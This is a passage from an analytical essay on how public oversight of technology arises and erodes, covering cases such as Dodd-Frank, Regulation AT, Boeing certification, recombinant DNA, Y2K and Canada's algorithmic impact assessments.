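An organisation that treats each complaint separately loses most of the information in it. Suppose a case officer thinks there is a 1% chance that her agency's method is faulty, and that a faulty method would make a successful appeal three times as likely. After one successful appeal she should raise her estimate to about 3%, and she can reasonably treat the case as a one-off. If ten officers each see one such appeal, all ten end up at about 3%.

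Somebody who saw all ten appeals would conclude that the method was almost certainly faulty, even though the same evidence left each officer almost sure it was sound. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 99, and each independent appeal triples them, so ten appeals bring them to about 600 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. Something similar happened in Michigan, where lawyers who saw many fraud findings fail on appeal worked out that the computer was to blame.

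Secrecy makes it harder for anyone to connect separate cases. AECL told American hospitals about a repair without telling them that a patient had been hurt. The Post Office settled the Cleveleys dispute privately, and the Australian tribunal that ruled against averaging in March 2017 did not publish the decision. Confidentiality can have good reasons, such as protecting a claimant's privacy. Staff may also write down fewer doubts if they expect newspapers to publish them. But an agency can publish how many appeals succeed, and on what grounds, without naming anyone.

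### What the cases can and cannot tell apart

The documents best support the explanation that warnings did not reach officials. With the Therac-25, Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits and the 737 MAX, someone reported a specific problem to the organisation that built or ran the system, and the organisation did not pass it on. Regulators and courts cannot act on a problem they don't know about, so we don't need voters or lobbyists to explain their inaction at that stage. Incentives may still explain why the organisations kept quiet.

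In other cases officials received the warning and still waited. The power industry's own panel said in 1997 that voluntary rules for the grid would no longer be enough, but Congress did not act until 2005. The FAA projected further 737 MAX crashes and let the aircraft keep flying. Bad incentives and honest caution would both have led to that decision. An official might have thought the risk tolerable until Boeing's repair was ready, or might have feared a dispute with Boeing more than the risk. Neither explanation fully accounts for the grid delay, because a disagreement over a petrol additive also held up the bill.

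Evidence and attention are also hard to separate, because a visible failure usually supplies both. The Horizon drama, however, brought attention without new evidence, and the prime minister promised a law within days. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office provided evidence, with much less publicity, that exchanges were not properly acting on the SEC staff's advice, but compulsory reviews began more than ten years later. These cases suggest that attention matters a great deal, but this is only one comparison, and a law to clear innocent people has fewer opponents than a rule about computers.

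Risk estimates that officials wrote down before a failure would be better evidence. If an official recorded that a system was dangerous and then did nothing, a lack of evidence could not explain the inaction. The closest example is the FAA's projection of about 15 more crashes, but the agency expected a repair within months when it made the projection, so it is consistent with both explanations.

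## What happens to oversight once the failure is forgotten?

If oversight starts because the public is paying attention, it should weaken when the public loses interest. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how interest rises and falls, using the environment as his example. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, which is confident that somebody can solve the problem. Once people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, their interest declines and they turn to another problem. Downs called this the issue-attention cycle, but he expected a problem that had been through it to keep getting more effort than one the public had not yet discovered.

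*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, and activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, though this varied by area. Welfare and transport both peaked in the 1960s, but welfare rose from about one change a year before that decade to two a year after it, while transport fell from 2.2 to 1.8. Because abolishing an agency also counts as activity, the figures show that governments stayed busy with a problem but not whether they stayed strict.

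### Two views of laws made in a crisis

Financial regulation has the longest record of laws that follow crashes, and two law professors, John Coffee of Columbia and Roberta Romano of Yale, draw opposite lessons from it. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, uses Mancur Olson's theory of why large groups organise badly to explain why banks usually beat investors in politics. A crisis briefly reverses this because an ambitious politician can then gain by organising on the public's behalf. Once public anger passes, the banks regain their advantage. Regulators weaken the rules and enforce them timidly, and eventually the legislature cuts back the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall of oversight the Regulatory Sine Curve.

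The main example in Coffee (2018), *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The Act required regulators to restrain bonuses that reward bankers for taking large risks. They drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither. The Act also put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision, and in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low, but points out that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two figures. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, also fell between them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the looser approach after 2018 had hindered its supervisors, though the bank's managers had also made basic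 mistakes.

Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that the trouble starts earlier, when legislators write the law. In her account, they have to be seen doing something before anyone knows what caused the crisis, so they adopt proposals already drafted for a different problem. The resulting laws are hard to repeal because a bill can die at many points in Congress. She would have such laws expire after five or six years unless Congress voted to keep them. Before that vote, a panel of independent experts with its own budget would recommend whether to keep, change or drop each law, using criteria written into the original law.

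Coffee objects that the financial industry would capture these reviews and use them to gut the law, and that bad provisions get fixed even without an expiry date. Romano replies that these objections conflict, because an administrative process captured by business would not repair laws in the public interest. She also says that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers represent investors better than Coffee allows, and that a public hearing in Congress is harder to capture than a regulator's quiet revision of its own rules.

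Coffee and Romano even disagree about how quickly the same provision was weakened. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls, which hit small firms hardest. Coffee says the requirement was "quickly cut back", while Romano says it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt only the smallest firms.

Romano's best evidence that reviews need not destroy anything is that most American states reviewed their agencies this way in the 1970s and closed no major ones. But the reviews don't guarantee a serious second look either. Kysar, a law professor, argued in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* (2011) that expiry dates don't tend to give legislators better information. The history of the CFTC, the futures regulator, supports this. Romano cites it as an agency that Congress created with an expiry date, but after its authorisation ran out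 in 2013, Congress kept funding it for years.

### A trading rule that never took effect

The clearest case of a reform withdrawn before it took effect also comes from the CFTC. After the Flash Crash and Knight Capital's losses, the agency asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading in 2013, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation AT, which would have required certain automated trading firms to register, run prescribed checks on their orders and give the agency their source code without a subpoena.

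The first round of consultation drew 54 letters. A second drew 19, all of which expressed concern. The CFTC proposed a softer version in November 2016, received 27 more letters, and withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by three votes to two. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) gives the agency's reasons. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, objected to registering firms that held no customers' money and to taking their code without a subpoena. He also thought that a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would have been "frozen in time" while trading changed.

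The CFTC withdrew Reg AT and instead proposed three short principles for exchanges. Exchanges would have to adopt rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The futures industry's association said the proposal was "based on extensive discussions" with its members and others (FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020)).

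This seems to closely resemble Coffee's curve, though the official reasons had some merit. Source code is a trading firm's most valuable secret, and an exchange's own five-second pause had ended the worst of the fall in 2010. But the agency could have dropped the demand for code and kept the checks on firms. Brian Quintenz, a commissioner who voted for the new principles, said they merely codified what exchanges were already doing. If he was right, ten years of work after the Flash Crash had added very little protection for futures markets.

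### The audit trail gets smaller

The consolidated audit trail, the record of share and options orders that the SEC demanded in 2012, was eventually built. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019 after it missed deadlines, and brokers didn't start reporting until June 2020. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a note by the law firm Katten, reports that annual costs rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing these costs.

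The SEC has since ended the reporting of personal information, so investigators have to ask the broker who was behind a trade. In March 2026 it also approved shorter data retention and less processing (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). The following month it opened a review of the entire audit trail, citing privacy, civil liberties, cybersecurity and cost, and asked whether to keep it at all (SEC, 2026).

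In August the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told staff to draft a repeal of the 2012 rule. According to the letter in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026), exchanges and brokers would keep reporting through the existing infrastructure, but to the SEC or a body it chose. The change would probably not be complete until late 2027. The securities industry's association, SIFMA, also wanted the SEC to take over the audit trail and pay for it out of its congressional budget (*It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, 2026).

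The case only partly fits Coffee's account. The industry has got much of what it asked for, but a system that costs over four times its estimate deserves a review whoever asks for one. SEC control would also make the trail more independent of the firms it monitors. But if the money came from an annual appropriation, a later Congress could underfund the trail without repealing anything.

### Fewer crash reports

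Federal crash reporting for automated vehicles has also shrunk. In December 2024 Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the reporting requirement, a rule Tesla disliked. NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, kept it but loosened it from June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, or a minor driverless-car crash if it did less than about $1,000 of damage.

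NHTSA said it wanted to concentrate on important safety information and remove duplicate reports. This reasoning has some merit, because several companies sometimes reported the same crash. Tesla also had a fair complaint about comparisons, because its cars transmit crash data, while a rival may learn of a crash only when somebody sues. Companies must still report crashes that cause a death, hospital treatment or airbag deployment, and those in which a car hits a pedestrian.

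But a car that keeps clipping parked vehicles may have a fault that will one day injure somebody, and that fault would show up first in collisions that cause little damage. The industry was also divided on this, which supports Romano's point that business is rarely a single interest group. Waymo uses crash data to argue that its cars are safer than human drivers, and that argument is more persuasive when the law requires the reports.

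### Boeing signs for its own aircraft again

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. Such a certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In 2022 the FAA did the same for the 787 because of manufacturing defects. Since 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA have issued certificates for both models in alternate weeks. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality, and that the change would give its inspectors more time to watch aircraft being assembled.

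Earlier that month, the FAA had proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a MAX that the colleague thought did not meet the standards. Boeing wanted to deliver the plane on schedule. Delegated staff had complained of this kind of "undue pressure" in 2016.

Still, the easing may be justified. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The FAA was issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself at the time, but its final check did not catch the missing bolts because the cabin wall hid that area. An inspector on the assembly line would have had a better chance of noticing. Issuing these certificates is also separate from approving a design, the stage at which the FAA lost track of the MAX's flight-control software.

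An exemption that Congress granted in December 2022 is more worrying. Under the 2020 law, the FAA had two years before it could no longer certify an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two more versions of Boeing's MAX were awaiting approval and would miss the deadline. Congress lifted it for them over the objections of victims' families. Boeing had argued that pilots who move between versions of the MAX are safer if the cockpits match. In return, Congress required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, including another source of data on the angle of the wings. Those improvements were a real concession, but Congress had still lifted the deadline the first time it became a problem for Boeing.

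### What lasted

Compulsory standards for the power grid have survived since 2007, and independent accident investigation has survived much longer. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and separated it from the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies freely.

The grid's standards body, NERC, and the safety board both have specialist staff and regular work between disasters. NERC audits the main operators about every three years. The safety board doesn't inspect anyone, but it investigates ordinary aircraft accidents as well as famous ones, which keeps its engineers in practice. Both have also had dependable funding. NERC's comes from charges that electricity users ultimately pay, under a budget that a federal regulator approves, and Congress funds the safety board. An oversight body can do little without funding.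 Congress established the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 on the safety board's model, but did not fund it until 1998.

The industries also gain from oversight. A utility benefits when an auditor visits a careless neighbour, and an airline needs to know whether the part that failed on a rival's aircraft is in its own. This feature probably matters most, because the CFTC has a professional staff, a regular budget and routine examinations of exchanges, and Regulation AT failed anyway. The firms it would have covered saw costs and hardly any benefit. But two surviving institutions are weak evidence for a theory, and it is easy to explain an institution's success in hindsight.

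NERC also removes some of its rules. In 2013 the federal regulator let it retire 34 requirements that did little for reliability. This is close to what Romano recommends, although no expiry date forced NERC to do it. The regime did not fall apart afterward, as Coffee might have feared it would.

### Rules for the last failure

An oversight regime can last and still target the wrong risks. Romano writes that regulation made under uncertainty tends to aim at "yesterday's perceived problem, rather than tomorrow's". After a failure, investigators list the causes and the public wants them dealt with, so the rules that follow are easy to write and check. For example, an auditor can see whether a tree is too close to a power line.

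The compulsory grid standards covered trees, operator training and control-room tools, which had all played a part in the 2003 blackout. They did not require power stations to prepare for cold. In February 2011 freezing weather shut down generators in Texas and neighbouring states, and federal and NERC staff recommended winter preparations. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. Ten years later a worse freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The first compulsory federal standards on preparing generators for cold took effect in April 2023.

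A broader duty, such as keeping a power station running in any foreseeable weather, would have covered the cold from the start. It would also have left each company to decide what was foreseeable, much as the Market Access Rule left Knight Capital to decide whether its own controls were good enough.

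## When has scrutiny of a technology begun before any accident?

Before a technology has caused an accident, legislators have to use published plans, specialists' advice and disasters elsewhere to guess which harms to guard against. Governments did this for computer records, recombinant DNA, research on human embryos and the year 2000 date fault, though none of these cases was quite as free of failure as it first appears.

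### A data centre that nobody built

In 1965 a committee of American social scientists proposed a national data centre that would preserve federal agencies' records, make them compatible and let researchers use them. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often didn't know what data existed (Kraus 2013, *Statistical Déjà Vu*).

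In July 1966 a House subcommittee chaired by Cornelius Gallagher held three days of hearings on the plan. Gallagher accepted that the planners wanted only statistics, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". The planners had no good answer. One newspaper ran the headline "A Giant Peeping Tom". Edgar Dunn, the consultant who had reviewed the idea for the government, wrote to colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea" what had started the controversy, though he later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". In August 1968 the subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until somebody had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

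People in the industry also spoke up early. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a post on a computer security history blog, quotes the engineer Paul Baran, who told the hearings that avoiding outside regulation was up to everyone who worked with shared computers.

No scandal had set this off. Kraus quotes a Census Bureau official who pointed out in 1968 that there had not been a single scandal over the misuse of census records. Records had arguably been misused, though. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer showed that in 1943 the bureau had given the Secret Service information on individual Japanese Americans in Washington, which a wartime law allowed. Because this disclosure had stayed hidden, it was not a visible failure.

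The hearings stopped one plan but did not affect existing files. A Senate survey that began in 1966 found that the federal government held more than three billion records on individuals, and *Look* magazine observed in 1968 that agencies could match one another's files with or without a new centre. The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* adds that Congress focused so much on the state that it gave too little attention to other dangers.

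In 1972 the health department set up a committee on automated records. Its chair described its proposals, which included a Code of Fair Information Practice, in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Ware, 1973). In his foreword to the committee's report, the health secretary, Caspar Weinberger, warned that some uses of computers might turn out to be "oversimplified solutions to complex problems", with victims among "our most disadvantaged citizens" (Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems, 1973). His words fairly describe Robodebt, which came 42 years later. But they wouldn't count as a warning under the rule used for the Therac-25, because they did not concern any particular system.

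The Privacy Act became law on December 31, 1974, less than five months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate. That scandal had shown officials trying to use government files against political opponents, so the law did follow a failure, though not one of computers. It gave people rights over their federal records but created no permanent regulator to enforce them.

### From a German state to Article 22

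The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, while it was moving its administration onto shared computers. The law set up a commissioner who could inspect the state's files and report to its parliament, but could not order changes. Sweden went further in 1973, after protests over its 1970 census, by requiring organisations to get permission from a new Data Inspection Board before keeping a computerised register of people. This was a very clear case of oversight in force before a visible failure. The process was laborious, however, and in 1982 Sweden relaxed the requirement for most registers.

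In France, officials studied the problem for years without deciding anything. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) notes that the Council of State made proposals in 1971 and the justice ministry did its own studies in 1972. Meanwhile, the national statistics institute was working on SAFARI, a project to link public files using a single identification number for each person. In March 1974 *Le Monde* published Philippe Boucher's article "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French" (title translated from Vie publique). The prime minister then forbade agencies to link any more files without his permission, and the government set up the commission. According to Vitalis's *Informatique et liberté*, the commission worked in public, unlike earlier groups of experts.

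The commission looked for people whose freedoms computers had already harmed, and found few. Private agencies were telling employers which workers to distrust, for example, but they still kept their files by hand. The commission recommended acting anyway, because most safeguards would take effect only gradually. This is a sensible response to Collingridge's dilemma. It avoided detailed technical rules, which it expected to go out of date, and proposed a permanent body that could investigate, issue warnings and make some rules of its own. It was also uneasy about the computer's reputation for never being wrong, since anyone who used one would have an interest in invoking its authority, as the Post Office later did with Horizon.

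A French law of 6 January 1978 set up an independent authority, the CNIL, according to PATSTEC, a French programme that preserves scientific heritage. The law also limited what computers could decide. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces this limit through drafts from 1976 to 2016.

| Text | Whom it bound | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|
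| French bill, 1976 | Courts and public agencies | Judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing |
| French law, 1978 | Courts | Basing such a judgment on a computer profile at all |
| French law, 1978 | Public agencies and private bodies | Basing such a decision solely on a computer profile |
| EU directive, 1995 | Public and private bodies in every member state | Solely automated evaluations with significant effects, unless a contract or a law allowed them |
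| GDPR, Article 22, since 2018 | The same | Much the same, with explicit consent as a further exception |

The French legislators had no domestic case in mind. They cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that officials would hide behind the computer. In the early 1990s, the European Commission still described the danger as one that might become a major problem in future.

The rule came early, but it has not been very strong. *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) describes Article 22 as a limit on fully automated decisions. Every EU country had a version of the rule when the Dutch tax authority began scoring parents in 2013, but it probably didn't apply because officials checked the applications that the model picked. Michigan's MiDAS, which could find a claimant guilty of fraud by itself, was much closer to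 what the French had imagined, but the state had no such rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in the EU rule by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 22 may now get weaker. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that a European Commission proposal would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October.

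### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that if the bacteria escaped, they might spread the virus's genes from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did.

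About 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, required its grantees to follow detailed guidelines.

The NIH guidelines combined secure laboratories with weakened bacteria. For one class of experiment, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could be expected to survive or pass on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The laboratories still had to be secure because a millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size might leave ten survivors.

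By making its guidelines a condition of grants, the NIH could act without waiting for Congress, which considered several bills in the following years and passed none. But companies that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. The NIH was also not fully independent, because it promoted the research, did some of it in its own laboratories and took advice mainly from biologists. Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closer to independent oversight. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied them, and the next year it passed an ordinance that covered companies too.

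Critics thought the scientists who organised Asilomar had chosen too narrow a question, because they kept the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had some justification, since four days was barely enough for the safety question, and biologists knew more about that than anyone else. But their choice of question also determined whose expertise counted, because theologians and arms control specialists had little to contribute on laboratory safety.

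No one is known to have fallen ill because of recombinant DNA, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The lack of illness doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary, because people were taking them at the time. In a more informative, direct test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice and found hardly any infection.

The biologists did know of failures in other work. Millions of people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, the virus in Berg's experiment. In 1973 smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. The same year, Kennedy held hearings on the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, so he was already sceptical of researchers who policed themselves when he took up recombinant DNA in 1975.

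### Fourteen days

In Britain, the success of in vitro fertilisation prompted its scrutiny. Louise Brown, the first child conceived outside the body, was born in July 1978, and researchers would obviously want to study the embryos that patients did not use. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should allow. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that age the primitive streak appears, the first sign of where the body will form. Biologists could argue about whether this stage mattered morally, but a limit set in days was easy to apply.

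Legislation took another six years. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but opponents used up the time available for it. The vote gave researchers a strong reason to want a regulator, since the alternative might be a ban. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body that year, and scientists campaigned for a law. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the authority it created began licensing in August 1991.

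It has stronger powers than most of the overseers in earlier cases. It can inspect a clinic or laboratory and refuse or withdraw its licence. Research on an embryo after the limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Whether this case was free of failure depends partly on the moral question that Parliament was trying to settle. Supporters of the research could say it had injured no one, but its opponents considered each embryo destroyed in a laboratory a grave harm, so for them the law came years too late. Fertility treatment, which the Act also covers, had already caused risky multiple pregnancies when clinics transferred several embryos at once.

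Licensing fertility clinics didn't prevent every later error. In 2002 the public learned that a clinic in Leeds had fertilised a woman's eggs with the wrong man's sperm. If that counts as the first visible failure, licensing began eleven years before it. The licensing authority already had the power to inspect the clinic, so nobody had to set up a regulator.

### A fault with a known date

Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old from Winona, Minnesota, got an invitation to join a kindergarten class because a search for people born in '88 had found her. In 2000 the same shortcut would affect most date calculations. A program working out the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60.

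The programmer Bob Bemer warned about the year 2000 problem in print in the 1970s, but few organisations did much about it until the mid-1990s. The delay fits the earlier calculation, in which an official counts only the harm that becomes public while she is in the job. In 1979 she could expect almost none of the harm to count, because she would probably have left by 2000 and expected somebody to replace the program anyway. By 1998 she could expect nearly all of it to count. The fixed date therefore helped only once it was near enough for the people in charge to expect the blame.

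By then regulators were using powers they already had. American bank examiners checked every federally insured bank and ordered some slow ones to catch up. In 1998 the SEC told listed companies what to disclose about their preparations, and it brought cases against 37 brokers that had not filed proper reports. That October, Congress passed a law limiting how companies' statements about the problem could be used against them in court, to encourage them to share what they knew. The Commerce Department estimated total American spending on the problem at about $100 billion.

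Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about why. The economist John Quiggin and other sceptics point out that countries and small firms that did little to prepare also had few serious problems. This is good evidence that some of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, but not that all of it was. Italy and Russia relied less on old custom-built programs than American banks did, and anyone who bought standard software got repairs that other customers had paid for. A fair test would compare banks that repaired their programs with similar banks that didn't, but examiners had made sure that every bank made the repairs.

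One program that people failed to correct for the year 2000 shows what others might have done if they had also been missed. From January until May 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. There had also been small failures before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of his cash registers, which crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. These early failures helped persuade doubtful managers, but the main argument for correcting programs in advance was arithmetic that anyone could check.

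### What made it possible to act first

| Case | What stood in for a failure | Who pushed | What the scrutiny could compel | Failures elsewhere that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data centre | A published plan | Members of Congress, the press | Nothing directly, though Congress controlled the money | Watergate, for the 1974 law |
| SAFARI | A plan exposed by a newspaper | *Le Monde* | Investigations and some binding rules, from 1978 | American crime scoring, more a fear than a failure |
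| Recombinant DNA | A proposed experiment | The biologists themselves | Precautions, as a condition of grants | Contaminated vaccine, laboratory smallpox, Tuskegee |
| Embryo research | A successful birth | Opponents, then researchers who feared a ban | Licences, with prison for serious breaches | Multiple pregnancies in fertility treatment |
| Year 2000 | A date | Programmers, then regulators | Disclosure, and repairs at banks | Rejected cards and other early errors |

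Almost every row has an entry in the last column. It is therefore fairly easy to find scrutiny that began before a technology had visibly failed, but much harder to find any that owed nothing to failures elsewhere. I chose these cases because scrutiny came early, so they can't show how often that happens, or how often the same conditions have not led to early scrutiny.

These cases do suggest that oversight comes faster when an existing body already has power over the technology. The NIH issued binding guidelines within 23 months of Berg's letter because it already funded the research. Where a new law was necessary, France took nearly four years from the article in *Le Monde*, and Britain took seven from the Warnock report to a working authority. The power grid's own experts warned publicly of problems in 1997, but no regulator had power over reliability, and binding standards took ten years.

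Whether insiders speak in public also matters. David Mason objected to Robodebt as clearly as Pollack objected to Berg's experiment. But Pollack spoke to Berg himself, who could stop the experiment and who then published his own doubts. Mason wrote to colleagues in his own department, so newspapers did not have the information to expose Robodebt as one had exposed SAFARI.

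## Do impact assessments, audits and reporting duties find faults before harm occurs?

The pause in recombinant DNA research and the exposure of SAFARI both depended on somebody deciding to speak up. Impact assessments, audits and reporting duties are meant to leave less to luck. They require somebody to look for faults at a set time, such as before a purchase or after a dangerous error, and to show a written record of the results to somebody else. How much this achieves depends on who looks for the faults and what the reader can do about the results.

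### Canada's questionnaire

Since April 2019 Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a new program that makes decisions about people, or helps officials make them. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, and the level sets the department's duties. These are two of the duties in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

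| Level | Risk score | Who takes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The program may | Nobody in particular |
| II | 26–50% | The program may | Nobody in particular |
| III | 51–75% | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions can take 15% off a system's risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department claims 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%. The system is then at Level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. That might be reasonable if the precautions work, but the department scores them itself. The instructions also tell officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the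 option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer because officials know less about it. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that a completed assessment contains little about why the system might go wrong.

Departments must publish their assessments. They had published 18 by April 2024 and 22 by that August, although an outside researcher had already counted hundreds of government uses of AI by April (CTV News, *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*). The government said this was because most of its AI does not directly affect individuals or businesses, which is at least partly right. It published a register of its AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the 409 entries were for internal use, leaving about 57 that were not. But a tool that sorts visa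 applications for an immigration officer could also count as internal, so the number of missing assessments could be small or large. Scassa's *Canada's proposed AI Register* says only that "some" of the required assessments are on the government's website.

Nobody outside a Canadian department had to confirm that it was complying with the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that departments don't have to work with the team that maintains the questionnaire, though that team thinks the assessments are better when they do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat did not propose until late 2024, in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that a senior official sign a compliance report for each system. The directive also exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them, and it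 does not cover Canada's tax agency (Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*), the counterpart of the Dutch authority that scored the parents.

Immigration lawyers have benefited most clearly so far. Nearly half of the 22 assessments came from the immigration department, and they are the main public source on how it sorts applications. According to Kaye, a document published with one of them helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants. Lawyers can use this to challenge decisions, so in practice the questionnaire has aided fire-alarm oversight.

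### The app that overruled the border officer

One of the assessed systems later failed in public, so we can check what its assessment had found. During the pandemic, travellers to Canada had to use the ArriveCAN app, which used their vaccination records to determine whether they were exempt from 14 days of quarantine. The public health agency completed the assessment in October 2021, eighteen months after the app's launch, and rated the app Level II. It chose that level partly because it expected a border officer to inspect any record the app could not verify, so a mistake would be brief and reversible.

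The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains why border officers did not correct the error. After an update on 28 June 2022, when some travellers with Apple devices saved a half-finished form and returned to it later, the app left their "exempt" field at its default value of "false". Officers used a separate program that determined the exemption correctly but did not show them the app's value. The app corrected its field only when an officer changed something, and officers had nothing to change for a properly vaccinated traveller. The app then told about 10,200 people to quarantine and threatened fines of up to C$5,000.

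The border agency had run more than 1,800 tests on this version of the app. It learned of the fault from travellers' complaints on 14 July and fixed it six days later.

The impact assessment for the ArriveCAN app contradicted itself about the app's role in decisions. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, told Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022) that one part of it allowed decisions "without direct human involvement", while another part had the app only assisting people. Someone assigned to resolve the contradiction might have found the weak point, which was that officers could neither see nor correct the app's answer. Nobody had that job, and Scassa made her comment after the failure.

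The privacy commissioner found that the border agency had broken the law and recommended that it correct the false records. The agency refused, but had corrected them by the day the commissioner's report went to Parliament, so publicity seems to have prompted the change.

### A vote before the purchase

In Seattle and Oakland, the city council must vote before police or other departments can acquire surveillance technology. Disputes over purchases, rather than accidents, led to both laws. Seattle's police had bought two drones with federal money without telling the council. The mayor ended the programme in February 2013, and the council passed its first ordinance that year and a much broader one in 2017. In Oakland, residents protested in 2014 against a plan to combine port and city camera feeds in one centre. The city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 and passed its ordinance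 in 2018.

The procedure is similar in both cities. A department that wants a technology writes a public report on what it does, what data it collects, who can see the data and how it might affect different groups. Residents comment, an advisory body reviews the report, and the council approves the technology, with or without conditions, or refuses it. In Oakland, residents can sue if the city breaks the rules.

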